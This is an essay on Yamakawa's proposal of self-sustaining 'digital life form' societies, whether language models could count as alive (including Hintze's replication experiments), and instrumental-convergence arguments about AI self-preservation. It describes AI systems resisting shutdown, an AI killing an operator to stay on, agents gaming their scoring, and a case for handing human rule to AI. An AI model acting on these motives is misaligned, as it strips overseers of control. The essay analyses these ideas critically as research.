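# Superintelligence as a digital life form: evolutionary accounts of AI societies

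## The Japanese proposal of a digital life form society

A digital life form society is a hypothetical population of artificial agents that runs on digital computers, maintains itself without human help and designs its own new members. The term comes from Hiroshi Yamakawa, an AI researcher at the University of Tokyo. Yamakawa expects AI to grow beyond human control, and asks what kind of society the machines would then form. He is hopeful that it might be more stable than human society, because its members would not need to multiply, fight over resources or cling to life as animals and people do.

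*Sustainability of Digital Life Form Societies* (Yamakawa, 2024) begins with the danger that people pose to themselves. It argues that technology is giving more people more destructive power, while humans still reproduce by exponential self-replication, in which each individual makes near-copies of itself and numbers multiply until resources run out. Yamakawa attributes aggression between groups to the resulting competition. He thinks digital agents could escape this competition because a computer can save an agent's state, suspend the agent and restart it later. The society would design, start and suspend members as needed (on-demand activation), and most would be dormant most of the time. Every member's own goals would have to serve one common goal.

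Yamakawa roughly estimates that AI will surpass human intelligence within a decade, and that digital life forms able to sustain themselves physically will follow several decades to a few hundred years later. He bases his claim about stability on a diagram that pairs 17 problems of biological life with 17 digital solutions. He writes of demonstrating that a digital society can live in peace, but he ran no simulation or experiment. The diagram can show at most that the idea is coherent, not how likely such a society is to be peaceful.

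### Basic concepts

Superintelligence means an AI that surpasses humans in almost all cognitive abilities. The legal study *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) uses nearly the same definition. The term covers only cognitive ability, so a superintelligent system could still depend on people for electricity, chips and repairs. In *The Path to Self-Sustaining AI*, Yamakawa (2024) treats intelligence as fundamentally different from the ability to sustain oneself in the physical world, and writes that AI systems still lack that ability.

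Selection is change in a population that occurs because some variants leave more copies or descendants than others. According to *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026), which tests language models against a Darwinian definition of life, selection requires reproduction, inherited variation, and differences in reproductive success. It doesn't require a mind or a plan. Bacteria that happen to tolerate an antibiotic will spread through a hospital ward without trying to.

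Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals tend to pursue the same means, such as staying in existence and gaining resources. Its best-known formulations are by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Yamakawa was already using one of Omohundro's examples in Dentsu-ho's 2015 interview *When artificial intelligence surpasses humanity, what will happen?* In the example, an AI whose only goal is to win at chess cannot keep learning if someone cuts the power, so it might copy itself to other computers over the internet. The pressure to survive comes from the agent's own reasoning about means, whereas selection could fill a population with survivors even if none of its members reasoned.

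Artificial life is a field that studies life by building systems with lifelike behaviour in software, hardware or chemistry. According to *OpenLife* (2026), one of its longstanding ambitions is to understand how living systems maintain themselves and act on their own behalf. Its researchers have never agreed on a definition of life, as *Artificial life* (2021), a survey of self-replicating systems, acknowledges.

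An emulation is a computer model of a particular human brain, detailed enough to behave as that person would. The economist Robin Hanson has described in detail what an economy of such copies might look like. Yamakawa's agents differ from emulations because engineers or other agents would design them from scratch. Even in his work on brain-inspired AI, Yamakawa uses the brain only as a coarse reference and does not aim for a perfect copy, as he explained in a Future of Life Institute interview (*Full Transcript*, 2017).

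### Machines as evolving life before Yamakawa

The idea that machines might be the next stage of evolution is older than the computer. In June 1863 the English writer Samuel Butler, then a sheep farmer in New Zealand, published a letter called "Darwin among the Machines" in a Christchurch newspaper. Butler described machines as a new kingdom of life that was advancing far faster than plants or animals had, and predicted that humans would one day be to machines what horses and dogs are to humans. He proposed destroying every machine while there was still time. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, instead welcomed intelligent robots as humanity's offspring and heirs in *Mind Children* (1988), and described how a person's mind might move into a computer. At about the same time, the computer scientist Christopher Langton defined artificial life as the study of "life as it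 could be" as well as life as we know it. *Self-Replicating Language Models* recounts how this freed the field from the constraints of life on Earth, and how some of its researchers later argued that evolving computer programs were already alive. Yamakawa's proposal relies on Langton's premise that life does not depend on any particular material, and its attitude to machines is much closer to Moravec's than to Butler's.

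### From peacekeeping to succession

Yamakawa's background is in engineering. He earned his doctorate at the University of Tokyo in 1992 for work on neural networks and reinforcement learning, joined Fujitsu Laboratories, and directed the AI laboratory of the internet company Dwango from 2014 to 2019. His online profile lists him as principal researcher at the University of Tokyo, chairperson of the Whole Brain Architecture Initiative and director of the AI Alignment Network. He co-founded the Initiative, a non-profit, in 2015 to promote the open development of general AI modelled on the architecture of the brain. The AI Alignment Network, chaired by Koichi Takahashi, connects people with a stake in AI and does public outreach. Takahashi (2024) gave the size of its active online community as about 100 people. Yamakawa's papers also list an affiliation with RIKEN, a large Japanese research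 institute.

The worry behind the papers is about weapons in general. In 2017, Yamakawa told the Future of Life Institute that the past was like a large field where everyone carries a bamboo spear, and the future like a very small room full of bombs. Ten billion people in that room could not watch and trust one another as ten people could.

Yamakawa's first full treatment, *Peacekeeping Conditions for an Artificial Intelligence Society*, appeared in 2019 in the journal *Big Data and Cognitive Computing*, and the volume *Artificial Superintelligence* reprints it. He proposed that AI might keep the peace among humans, who have never managed it by themselves. He set three conditions: the AI system must run continuously and stably, it must be able to intervene in a way that maintains peace, and humanity must share at least a minimal common value for it to act on. The paper addresses only the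 first condition. Yamakawa imagined a group of agents that humans send to another planet to make it habitable. Each agent breaks the shared mission down into sub-goals that suit its own body, task and surroundings. Because these sub-goals diverge and resources are limited, the agents come into conflict. His solution was a system in which agents share their goals, monitor one another and submit disputes to a third agent. He also assumed that no agent ever pretends, lies or betrays, which removes much of the difficulty.

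Four years later, in the 2023 preprint *Life revolution scenario*, Yamakawa and Matsuo cast digital life forms as humanity's successors rather than its peacekeepers, and argued that humans should hand over rule to a society of them. Yutaka Matsuo is an AI researcher at the University of Tokyo who helped start the discussions that led to the Whole Brain Architecture Initiative. The two argued that all life shares one goal, the survival of information, which means carrying valuable information into the future. They admitted that their physical argument does not prove this, and adopted it because they saw no promising alternative. Much of their proposal depends on this assumption. If information is what has to survive, humans are one carrier among several, so Yamakawa and Matsuo called on humanity to move away from its preoccupation with its own species. They hoped that people would raise the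 digital life forms as successors, "with parental love", and then step down by choice. They also accepted, without Butler's alarm, his comparison that humans would be to the new rulers roughly what other animals and plants are to humans now.

Yamakawa and Matsuo recommended the handover only as a possible next best option if humanity is likely to squander its resources, fight itself into ruin or lose its position to AI anyway. They listed as limitations that nobody had yet identified the technology a digital society would need to sustain itself, and that they had given only one example of a path to a stable one.

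The article never appeared in the journal they had submitted it to. In a note at the head of *Sustainability of Digital Life Form Societies*, Yamakawa writes that it was withdrawn after "careful consideration", but he gives no reason. He then reworked the first half for a 2024 conference on robot ethics, emphasising what the findings contribute to humanity's survival.

The 2024 version drops the 2023 version's account of what life is and its case for a voluntary handover. It also changes the common goal of the digital society from the survival of information to survival alone. It concludes that a digital society can become a stable foundation for sustaining human society, whereas the 2023 version concluded that humans should make way.

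The intermediate reasoning hardly changed, however. Yamakawa reused the diagram, and its top-level solution still describes digital life forms as the "technological rulers" of the world after the technological explosion. Humans therefore lose control in the 2024 account, as they did in the 2023 one, but Yamakawa no longer advises them to give it up willingly.

The new conclusion is also hard to derive from the diagram. Yamakawa calls a digital society's ability to sustain itself a critical prerequisite for supporting human societies. That seems right, but meeting the prerequisite is not enough, since a society of machines could be peaceful, thrifty and very durable and still do nothing for people. Yamakawa himself expects that digital life forms that start with human-friendly goals will probably become more concerned with their own survival over time. In 2019 he set one condition for the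 stability of the AI society and separate ones for its usefulness to humans. The later paper gives a fuller argument for stability but adds little on usefulness.

The companion paper for the same conference, *The Path to Self-Sustaining AI*, addresses the gap that Yamakawa and Matsuo had admitted in 2023. In it, Yamakawa lists 21 technologies that AI would need to survive physically without people. Yamakawa also estimates, with the help of language models, that complete independence could take more than a century at the technology level of the time, but much less if humans assist.

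### Post-Singularity Symbiosis

These papers feed a wider research programme that Yamakawa calls Post-Singularity Symbiosis, "singularity" being the usual name for the point at which AI overtakes human intelligence and begins to improve itself. He set it out in June 2024 in *Proposing the Post-Singularity Symbiotic Researches*, an essay on the forum LessWrong. Its subject is how humanity could survive and keep its values in a world where a superintelligence has the dominant influence. Yamakawa breaks the starting point, that humans cannot control superintelligence as they wish, into three premises:

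- Superintelligence arrival realism: superintelligence beyond human control is highly likely to emerge, because the technology is becoming feasible and because halting its development is difficult.
- Superintelligence-centred long-termism: the superintelligence that survives will be motivated to maintain its software, as information, and the hardware that supports it.
- Conditional preservation of human values: given all this, people should look for ways to adapt, survive and develop while keeping their current values as far as possible.

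The premise about long-termism seems to conflate two mechanisms. Yamakawa bases it on instrumental convergence, or what a capable agent would work out for itself. But the phrase "that survives" suggests selection, in which the AIs still around after a long time tend to be kinds that preserved themselves, however they came to do so. A remedy for one mechanism may not affect the other. Even if engineers built an AI with no reason to preserve itself, selection among many AI systems could still favour another system that has one.

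The premise about human values is an aim, and a reader could reject it while accepting both forecasts. Yamakawa and Matsuo nearly did this a year earlier, when they were willing to count it a success if information about humanity survived in a digital society. The 2024 programme again focuses on living people.

Yamakawa sorts the research into three areas. The first, analysis of superintelligence, covers its motives, its decisions and the factors that could destabilise a society of such systems, and includes the papers on digital life forms. The second, guidance, covers attempts to influence superintelligence in humanity's favour. For example, he considers letting a superintelligence believe that humans hold various kill switches, but warns that such deception could destroy trust between the two sides. The third, human enhancement, covers education, social institutions and the search for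 purpose in a world that may no longer need human labour.

He presents all this as insurance. He writes that the results might go unused, because superintelligence may take more than a century, humanity may decide to stop its development, or somebody may find a way to control it. That is a reasonable defence of the research, and it doesn't require the premises to be certain. It leaves open how much effort should go into preparing for a loss of control and how much into preventing one.

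The programme has since changed its name and some of its content. In *Toward the Post-Singularity Symbiosis Research*, Yamakawa, Hayashi and Okamoto (2024) extended its aim to the well-being of AI as well as humans. In *Proposing a Vision for the "Necessary Alliance for Intelligence Advancement"*, Yamakawa (2025) added the hypothesis that advanced AI may, under certain conditions, converge on benevolent values. This is more optimistic than his earlier guess that superintelligence would put its own preservation first and humanity second. In January 2026 the work became part of the AI Alignment Network, as Yamakawa (2026) announced in *Greetings on the Establishment of “Intelligence Symbiosis Chapter”*.

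A month later, Yamakawa revised the underlying theory in *Three Path Consilience for Dureon*. He argues that the tendency to preserve oneself and gather resources does not depend on having goals, and that anything that persists by drawing on a flow of energy, including hurricanes, has this tendency to varying degrees.

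## What would make an AI system a form of life

A hurricane persists, but few people would call it alive, so life must require more than persistence. Scientists disagree about what else it takes. For *What Lives?*, Bender, Kofman and colleagues (2025) asked 68 researchers from biology, physics, computer science and neighbouring fields to define life in about three sentences. The team used language models to help sort the answers into eight clusters. In 54% of the definitions, life was a matter of degree. Fourteen definitions involved replication, evolution or heredity, and 17 involved autonomy, agency or goals. The team picked the respondents by hand, so these numbers do not measure scientific opinion in general. The question was still open in July 2026, when Kofman, Adami and colleagues (2026) published *Defining Life*, a conversation about it among more than thirty scientists.

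### Five families of definitions

Arend Hintze, who studies digital evolution at Dalarna University in Sweden, groups definitions of life into five families in *Self-Replicating Language Models*. He also considers whether a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, counts as alive under each.

- Thermodynamic: life maintains its order by consuming free energy (energy that can do work) from its environment. The physicist Erwin Schrödinger proposed this in 1944. A language model needs energy too, and training turns electricity into the order of a trained model.
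- Chemoton: life couples a metabolism, a membrane and a template that carries information. The Hungarian chemist Tibor Gánti proposed this model of a minimal cell in 1971. A language model has no metabolism or membrane. It does carry information, but whether that information can serve as a template for its own reproduction is an open question.
- Autopoietic, or "self-producing": life is a network that produces its own components and its own boundary. The definition comes from the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela. Hintze thinks language models come close, because they already write some of the code and training data that go into other language models. They also have a boundary, the file that holds them, although they do not build it.
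- Darwinian: life is "a self-sustaining chemical system capable of Darwinian evolution", a wording that NASA uses. A language model would need to reproduce, pass on variation and differ from others in reproductive success.
- Holistic: life is a cluster of properties, or a matter of degree, and no single criterion decides. This family gives no sharp test for language models or anything else.

Hintze reads the autopoietic definition generously. A cell makes most of its own parts, including the membrane, whereas a language model contributes text to a process in which people supply the chips, buildings and electricity. The thermodynamic comparison is also loose, because a trained model stored on a disk keeps its order without consuming energy, while most organisms soon fall apart without it. Bender and colleagues more cautiously suggest that current language models process information and behave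 as if they had goals, but lack material autonomy and do not maintain themselves.

Hintze chose to test the Darwinian definition without the word "chemical", in keeping with Langton's "life as it could be". This makes the question testable, but a positive answer would not show that a language model is alive in any of the other senses.

### Yamakawa and Matsuo's definition

Yamakawa and Matsuo base their own definition of life on physics. In a universe where everything moves toward disorder, they see two ways for something to remain stable. It can settle into a uniform state of lowest energy, like an atom in its ground state. Or it can stay in a dynamically stable state, in which it consumes energy and keeps replicating and repairing its structures and information. They assume that life is a dynamically stable state.

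They then argue that a reproducible, autonomous, decentralised system could maintain such a state for a long time. Because it consists of many individuals, it can lose some and repair itself. Reproduction replaces the losses, and autonomy keeps the individuals active. Their example is the biosphere, which has passed on DNA for billions of years even though the organisms in it die.

This definition combines the thermodynamic idea with something like autopoiesis, and it applies more naturally to a whole population than to an individual. It does not require inherited variation or selection, so a biosphere in which every organism copied itself perfectly would still qualify as long as the biosphere kept repairing itself.

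Yamakawa and Matsuo define a digital life form as a life form constructed in a reproducible form on digital computers. Nearly all software is reproducible, so the definition depends mainly on what "life form" means. An agent seems to count as part of life, on their account, if it has a place in a society that maintains itself. No such society exists yet. They expect that a digital life form able to replicate itself completely would at first have to be as large as a factory, since computers come from chip factories, and that it might be easier to build in space.

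### The case against calling language models alive

De Collibus, in *Are Large Language Models "alive"?* (2023), argues that people who wonder whether a chatbot is alive are confusing life with intelligence. A mosquito or a dust mite is alive without being very clever. Living things evolved intelligence as a tool for staying alive, and nobody has shown that intelligence by itself can lead to life. De Collibus adds that people can switch a language model off and restart it, and that it is never "alive" or "dead" at any point in the process. He also considers the question premature because simulated life is still crude. Researchers in the OpenWorm project, for example, were still struggling to simulate one small nematode.

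De Collibus allows that a far more advanced language model, living in an artificial environment, might one day count as alive. He guesses that it would behave more like an elephant, which mostly seeks food and water, than like a machine trying to rule the world.

Hintze agrees that fluency doesn't show whether a system is alive but rejects the argument from complexity. Viruses and simple digital organisms can evolve, though both are far simpler than a nematode. The Darwinian definition requires only that a language model can have offspring that inherit variation and reproduce in turn. Researchers can test both conditions without waiting for a complete simulated worm.

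That reply does not address the objection that AI systems can be switched off, but the objection is weak. Bacterial spores and dried tardigrades also stop and start again, and biologists do not conclude that they were never alive. Yamakawa calls dormancy in a digital agent "temporary death" and counts it as an advantage.

A more serious objection is that a language model runs on machines and code it did not make, so it is not self-sustaining in the way NASA's wording requires. Hintze replies that no organism meets such a strict standard. Humans need a mate and essential amino acids, and a virus relies on its host for its entire metabolism and replication machinery. The comparison with viruses is fair, but it makes the claim more modest, since it is disputed whether viruses are alive. It is also of limited help to Yamakawa, because a language model that needed people as a virus needs a host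 might be alive in some sense but could not belong to a society that has to manage without people.

Some critics doubt that a computer program could qualify as life. *Indeterminism in Large Language Models* summarises their argument that these systems lack key properties of life, so they cannot be alive and can only simulate making sense of the world. *Artificial intelligence is algorithmic mimicry* (2023) concludes that artificial "agents" are not proper agents and will not become so. This argument is strongest against a program running on hardware that somebody else maintains. A society of machines that made its own chips and power stations would be harder to dismiss, because it would produce its own components.

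### Von Neumann's self-reproducing machine

In the late 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann worked out how a machine could reproduce in a way that allows evolution. *From Idea to Reality*, a history of early self-reproducing machines, explains that he set aside trivial cases such as the growth of crystals. He wanted machines that could become more complex over the generations and eventually solve difficult problems. *Von Neumann and Natural Selection* describes his goal as finding the minimum complexity needed for evolution by natural selection.

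A machine that builds things from descriptions can build a copy of itself if it has a description of itself. But the copy also needs a description, or it cannot reproduce. If the description had to include a description of itself, that one would have to include another, and so on without end. Von Neumann avoided the regress by using the description twice. His machine has a building unit A, a copying unit B, a control unit C and a tape that carries the description. If Φ(X) stands for the description of any machine X, reproduction works like this:

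1. A reads the tape Φ(A + B + C) as instructions and builds a new A + B + C.
2. B copies the same tape without interpreting it.
3. C coordinates the two and puts the new tape into the new machine.

The result is another A + B + C with its own tape Φ(A + B + C), which can repeat the process. Cells use DNA in the same two ways, as instructions for making proteins and as a text to copy. Von Neumann had proposed his scheme by 1948, five years before James Watson and Francis Crick described the double helix.

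The tape also allows the machine to evolve. Suppose the machine has an extra part D that does something useful, and an error alters the description of D on the tape. The machine's offspring will have an altered D and an altered tape, so they will pass the change on. If D itself is damaged but the tape is not, the offspring will not inherit the damage. An error in the description of A, B or C is more dangerous, because it may leave the offspring unable to reproduce. *On Self-Reproduction and Evolvability* emphasises that von Neumann wanted machines robust enough to survive some mutations and pass them on.

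Von Neumann designed a self-reproducing machine in detail on a grid of squares, but the machine and its tape needed about 200,000 squares, far more than computers of the time could handle. Pesavento described an implementation in 1995 in *von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Machine*. The design didn't account for energy, and the machine couldn't repair itself. It could in principle evolve without maintaining itself, so a system can be alive in the Darwinian sense without being alive in the self-maintaining sense.

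The Darwinian conditions can also be very easy to meet. Nils Aall Barricelli, who ran the first evolution experiments on a computer in 1953, had begun by hand on graph paper. He let whole numbers copy themselves along a strip of squares, with a mutation whenever two copies collided. The numbers reproduced and inherited their mutations, but Barricelli saw that they would never become more than numbers. He got more interesting results when he changed the rules so that numbers depended on one another to reproduce. Few people would call the first version alive, which suggests that the Darwinian conditions alone are too weak a test for life.

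### Hintze's replicating language models

A language model normally cannot read its own weights, the numbers it learned in training. But other researchers had already shown that a model that can work with files on a computer can copy the file containing its weights. The copy is exact, so selection has no variation to act on. Hintze therefore looked at other ways a language model might reproduce, and tested three of them.

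| Way of reproducing | What offspring inherit | Source of variation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the weight file | The exact weights | None | Replicates but cannot evolve |
| Producing a genome from which a new model learns | The genome, a text | Errors in producing the text | Replicates, and selection improves it |
| Copying the weights with mutations | The weights | Random changes to the weights | Breaks down, freezes or stalls |
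| Teaching a child model | The genome and part of the parent's knowledge | Errors in producing the text | Copies the genome well but the knowledge poorly |
| Copying the weights and training the copy further | The weights and a body of text | Changes to the text | Not tested |

The genome is a text that meets von Neumann's condition because it contains the instructions for making the next model, and that model also learns to reproduce it. Hintze's first ancestor had about 1.2 million parameters, far fewer than the models behind chatbots, and it learned only its own genome. He sampled 20 offspring in each of three generations and found 14, 15 and 14 exact copies of their parent. All the others had lethal mutations, because nearly any change broke the genome. The ancestor could replicate, but it lacked the robustness that von Neumann wanted.

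Hintze tested whether offspring could inherit a mutation by adding text to the genome that offspring copied but never used. A harmless misspelling then appeared in one viable offspring. All 20 of its children inherited it, and so did all 20 offspring of one of those children.

To test selection, he started with a deliberately poor copier. Only about 5.5% of its offspring were exact copies. A population of 100 of its descendants competed for a fixed amount of computation, and over 16 generations the share of exact copies rose to 92%. Two mutations accounted for the improvement, one that made the model larger and one that made it learn faster. All 88 members still viable at the end carried both. The population nearly failed early on, with only 7 to 12 viable members in each of the first three generations after the start.

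In an earlier run, Hintze rewarded fast copying without checking whether the copies could reproduce. A mutant that barely trained its model took 99 of the 100 parent slots in generation 17. Its offspring were sterile, and the population died out in the next generation.

He also followed single lineages for longer and found that selection maintained or improved what it acted on, while the rest drifted. One lineage carried a controller for a simple game of catching small falling blocks and avoiding large ones, and selection produced a perfect controller in 107 steps. Another carried 100 facts that gave it no advantage. After 300 steps, 26 of them had mutated and the model answered 84 of the 100 questions correctly.

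These experiments show that a language model can evolve in the Darwinian sense, although the models that evolved were tiny and could do little besides copy themselves. They also relied heavily on their environment, which carried out the training and drew each offspring's genome from its parent. Hintze compares this to the help a virus gets from a host cell. Another language model, Claude Opus 5.5, wrote the ancestors, so the replicators did not arise by themselves.

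### Breakdown and freezing

Passing on the weights directly avoids having to train a new model in every generation. Hintze tried this with 100 populations at each of four mutation rates, for up to 5,000 generations. The ancestors handled 50% of the falling blocks correctly. Their viable descendants improved only to between 57% and 60% on average, then stalled. At the highest mutation rate, most populations died out because mutations that broke the copying mechanism accumulated faster than selection could remove them.

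Twelve populations instead stopped changing because a mutation had disabled the step that introduces mutations, so parents produced exact copies. This mutation spread because a parent that makes exact copies never has a child with a new lethal mutation. Hintze tried to prevent this in 80 further populations by giving exact copies a fitness of zero, and all 80 died out.

This may be Hintze's most relevant result for digital life. Selection tends to lower mutation rates in organisms too, because most mutations that have any effect are harmful. But chance and the resources needed for accurate copying keep the rate above zero. A program can copy itself perfectly using few resources, so selection can favour a lineage that stops evolving, even if it would have benefited from further change. The experiments cover small models and a narrow range of settings, and Hintze leaves open whether a better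 design could avoid the problem. But the advantage of exact copying does not seem to depend on the details of the game.

### Why teaching is still impractical for large models

A large language model contains far more knowledge than it could write out in a genome. The Chinese company Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A parent model does not have this training text to pass on, so it can only generate new text for its child to learn from.

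Hintze tried this with Qwen3-0.6B, one of the smallest models of its kind but still about 500 times as large as his first ancestor. Producing and training a child on 2 billion tokens takes about two days on a rented data-centre chip, or three on a consumer graphics card. The child copied the genome almost perfectly, but on standard tests it recovered only about a third of its parent's lead over random guessing. It kept more of the facts its parent predicted with the most confidence, and did worse on text unlike its parent's usual output. Hintze expects each further generation to lose more.

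More training would help, but it is unclear how much. The best-fitting curve levels off at about 41% of the parent's lead, but a straight line fits his data as well. He estimates that a child trained on 10 billion tokens would know about two thirds of what its parent knows and take 10 to 16 days to make. Making 100 such children on one consumer graphics card would take about four and a half years.

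That last figure is an obstacle for a hobbyist, but a large company could train the children in parallel, and Hintze accepts that cheaper hardware and better algorithms may change this. The loss of knowledge is harder to solve. A parent must also be able to write a working genome. The smallest model that managed this had 27 billion parameters, 45 times as many as Qwen3-0.6B, so no model in the study was both small enough to reproduce by teaching with few resources and able to write its own replicator.

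### Designed members and Darwinian evolution

Yamakawa's digital life forms would have little use for any of these methods, because their society restores saved agents exactly and designs new ones on demand. Darwinian evolution requires offspring that are similar to their parents but not identical. Restored agents would be identical to the saved ones, and newly designed agents might bear little resemblance to any parent.

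Selection can continue for a time even when agents are copied exactly. If a society contains several kinds of agent and copies some more often than others, those kinds will become more common. But copying alone adds no new kinds, so selection ends once one kind has replaced the others. Further evolution needs new variants, which in Yamakawa's society come from design.

The designs themselves could count as evolving. Yamakawa expects the whole society to share and reuse its design data. A successful design could then appear, with modifications, in many later agents, while a poor one disappeared. This would involve the three Darwinian conditions of inheritance, variation and unequal success, which do not require variation to be random.

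Hintze, however, also requires that whatever evolves replicate itself. His example is a bus schedule that engineers improve with a genetic algorithm, a program that varies candidate solutions and keeps the better ones. Selection improves the schedule, but the schedule is not alive because it does not copy itself. Designs in a shared library are more like bus schedules than bacteria, because the society copies them. The society as a whole does not meet the Darwinian definition either, because Yamakawa describes one society with one common goal, and selection cannot act on a population of one.

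A society of digital life forms built as Yamakawa describes would therefore be alive mainly in the sense that it maintains itself, using energy to repair itself and replace its members. If it could also make its own hardware, it would come much closer to autopoiesis than any language model does. The society could more reasonably be called alive than its individual agents, which would depend on it for their design, activation and hardware. Self-maintenance is a reasonable sense of "life", since a mule is alive even though it usually cannot reproduce. The largest cluster of definitions that Bender and colleagues found, with 24 of the 68, describes life as self-maintaining and goal-directed, which fits the proposal well.

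It also suits Yamakawa's purpose, since he blames exponential self-replication for conflict and waste. The drawback is that the society would have to adapt by design. Evolution can produce a solution that nobody understands if enough variants are tried, but designers have to recognise a problem and know roughly where to look for a solution.

The two kinds of life might not remain distinct. In Hintze's untested method, a model copies its weights and trains the copy further on text that it inherits and varies, so offspring would inherit what their parents had acquired. He calls this "Lamarckian self-modification", after the biologist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, and does not count it as Darwinian life, though he thinks it might be life of another kind. Digital agents that learn and then copy themselves would do something similar. If the copies differed in how often they were copied again, and passed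 those differences on, selection could act on them even in a society that had meant to avoid it.

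## How an AI could come to pursue its own survival

An AI could come to pursue its own survival in three ways. People could design it to do so, the AI could work out that surviving would help it achieve some other goal, or selection could leave only systems that preserve themselves. People sometimes consider only one of these. TurnTrout, in *Review of debate on instrumental convergence*, criticises an article that claimed AI has no survival instinct because it never needed to evolve. Evolution may well produce survival instincts, but that doesn't mean nothing else can.

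In *The Path to Self-Sustaining AI*, Yamakawa discusses how an AI could come to pursue its own survival through design or through its own reasoning. He began by asking ChatGPT when it would be motivated to survive for a long time, and its answer covered both. On design, he suggests that people might build self-repair and self-preservation into machines that have to work for a long time, such as spacecraft on long missions, military machines in the deep sea and systems that manage power grids for many years. The designers would at least know that they had done so, and could try to set limits.

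His examples of reasoning include an AI that competes with others for resources and one that makes long-term decisions for a company. Self-preservation would then be a by-product of some other goal, so it could appear in a system whose designers never considered it. Most of the debate is about this possibility.

### Omohundro's chess robot

Omohundro (2007), in *Paper on the Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless somebody explicitly counteracts them. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a lecture he gave in March 2008, explains the reasoning with a robot that only wants to play chess. The argument goes roughly like this:

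1. An intelligent system has a goal and takes the actions in the world that are most likely to achieve it. It doesn't matter what the goal is or what kind of program the system uses.
2. Better software or hardware would help with everything the system does later, so it will want to improve itself.
3. A careless change could alter its goals, and future versions would then work for something else. The system will therefore want to understand itself and to express its goals as a utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a number for how desirable it is.
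4. It will protect its utility function, because a robot that stops valuing chess will play less chess.
5. It will protect itself, because a robot that someone has turned off plays no chess at all.
6. It will gather space, time, energy and matter, because these help with almost any goal.

Omohundro supports the step about utility functions with a theorem from economics. An agent that doesn't act as if it maximises expected utility (the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities) can lose resources and get nothing in return. Suppose it prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. It could drive in circles forever without being better off. Omohundro expects a self-improving AI to find and remove such inconsistencies, including ones that nobody is exploiting yet.

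Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, points out that an agent with incoherent beliefs loses little if it never meets a clever bookmaker or refuses to bet, so it may face little pressure to become consistent. But the case for self-protection holds without perfect consistency, as long as the agent cares about what happens later and takes its own shutdown into account when it plans.

Omohundro (2013) extends the example in *Rational agents have universal drives*, arguing that if the robot expects its operator to keep trying to unplug it, it will have a reason to kill the operator, and nothing in a utility function that contains only chess counts against murder. This conclusion depends heavily on the goal being so narrow. Omohundro recommends building AI with cooperative goals and backing them with laws and enforcement like those that restrain human criminals.

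### Bostrom's more cautious version

Bostrom distinguishes two claims. The orthogonality thesis is that how intelligent an agent is puts almost no limit on what its final goal could be, a final goal being something the agent wants for its own sake. The instrumental convergence thesis is that some means are useful for a wide range of final goals. Bostrom lists self-preservation, keeping one's final goals, cognitive enhancement, better technology and more resources.

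He argues that an agent with a goal that extends into the future has some reason to continue existing, even if it places no value on its own life. In many scenarios, if the agent still exists later, it can do things that make achieving the goal more likely.

Bostrom dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests an urge that willpower has to resist. Filing a tax return is useful for many human goals, but nobody would say people have a drive to do it. Unlike an animal that fears death, an agent that values survival only as a means should lose interest in it as soon as it stops helping.

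### What the agent has to be like

The argument assumes that the agent can represent its own shutdown as an event it could prevent, and that it looks for ways to do so. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018), an essay from a Dutch research project, objects that a chess program does neither. The program searches board positions, and its goal has no meaning outside that search. More computing power would make it better at chess but never lead it to guard its power supply.

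The objection seems right about ordinary chess programs. But Omohundro's robot acts in the physical world by definition, so the objection mainly shows that chess is a misleading example. AI agents that can run commands and edit files have a much wider range of actions, which may include changing the computers they run on. Such agents can also pursue aims outside their assigned task. The evaluation organisation METR found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that a large group of AI agents had acted together, apparently to learn how they were scored.

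Whether an AI would pursue its own survival depends partly on how it makes decisions. *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology* points out that nobody worries about rocks seizing power, because rocks have no purposes that power would serve. An AI could, for example, be very good at prediction without choosing its outputs for their long-term effects. Such an AI would be intelligent in one sense but have no reason to stay switched on.

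Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, adds that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. On one possible account, an action promotes a goal if it makes success more likely. But survival might make success only very slightly more likely, and it isn't obvious how much reason that would give an agent to resist shutdown.

### Gallow's objection

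In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow distinguishes what would be useful to an agent from what the agent is likely to pursue. Being a billionaire would help Gallow achieve many of his goals, but he is unlikely to try to become one, because it would take time and he might fail. Similarly, an AI that wanted only to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would have no reason to stockpile resources first, because that would delay the delivery. Thorstad, in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, also finds that Bostrom's thesis combines two claims, that something would be useful to an agent and that the agent is likely to pursue it.

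Gallow then asks what a superintelligent agent would do if nobody knew anything about its desires. He represents its desires by a function D, which assigns a number D(W) to every way the world could turn out, W. If an action A would lead to W with probability P_A(W), the expected utility of A is

EU(A) = Σ D(W) × P_A(W),

summed over all the possible worlds. The agent chooses the action with the highest expected utility. To model ignorance about its desires, Gallow treats each D(W) as an independent random number. All of them have the same average, μ, and each is as likely to be above μ by a given amount as below it by that amount.

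Now compare two actions, A and B. Since the probabilities for each action add up to one, μ cancels out of the difference:

EU(A) − EU(B) = Σ (D(W) − μ) × (P_A(W) − P_B(W)).

Every D(W) − μ is equally likely to be positive or negative, so the whole difference is too. An agent making a single choice between staying on and shutting down is therefore as likely to prefer one as the other. Each set of desires that favours survival has an equally probable opposite that favours shutdown.

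With more than two options, the probabilities need not be equal, but Gallow shows that none can be very low. If the descriptions of the worlds include what the agent did, each of n options has a probability of at least 1/2ⁿ⁻¹, which is 25% for three options and 12.5% for four.

However, Gallow finds three biases. One is towards actions that leave less to chance. The expected utility of an action with uncertain results is an average over many possible outcomes, so it is usually middling and rarely the highest among several options. He sees no general link between this bias and survival, because the survival of a highly disruptive agent might leave more to chance than its destruction.

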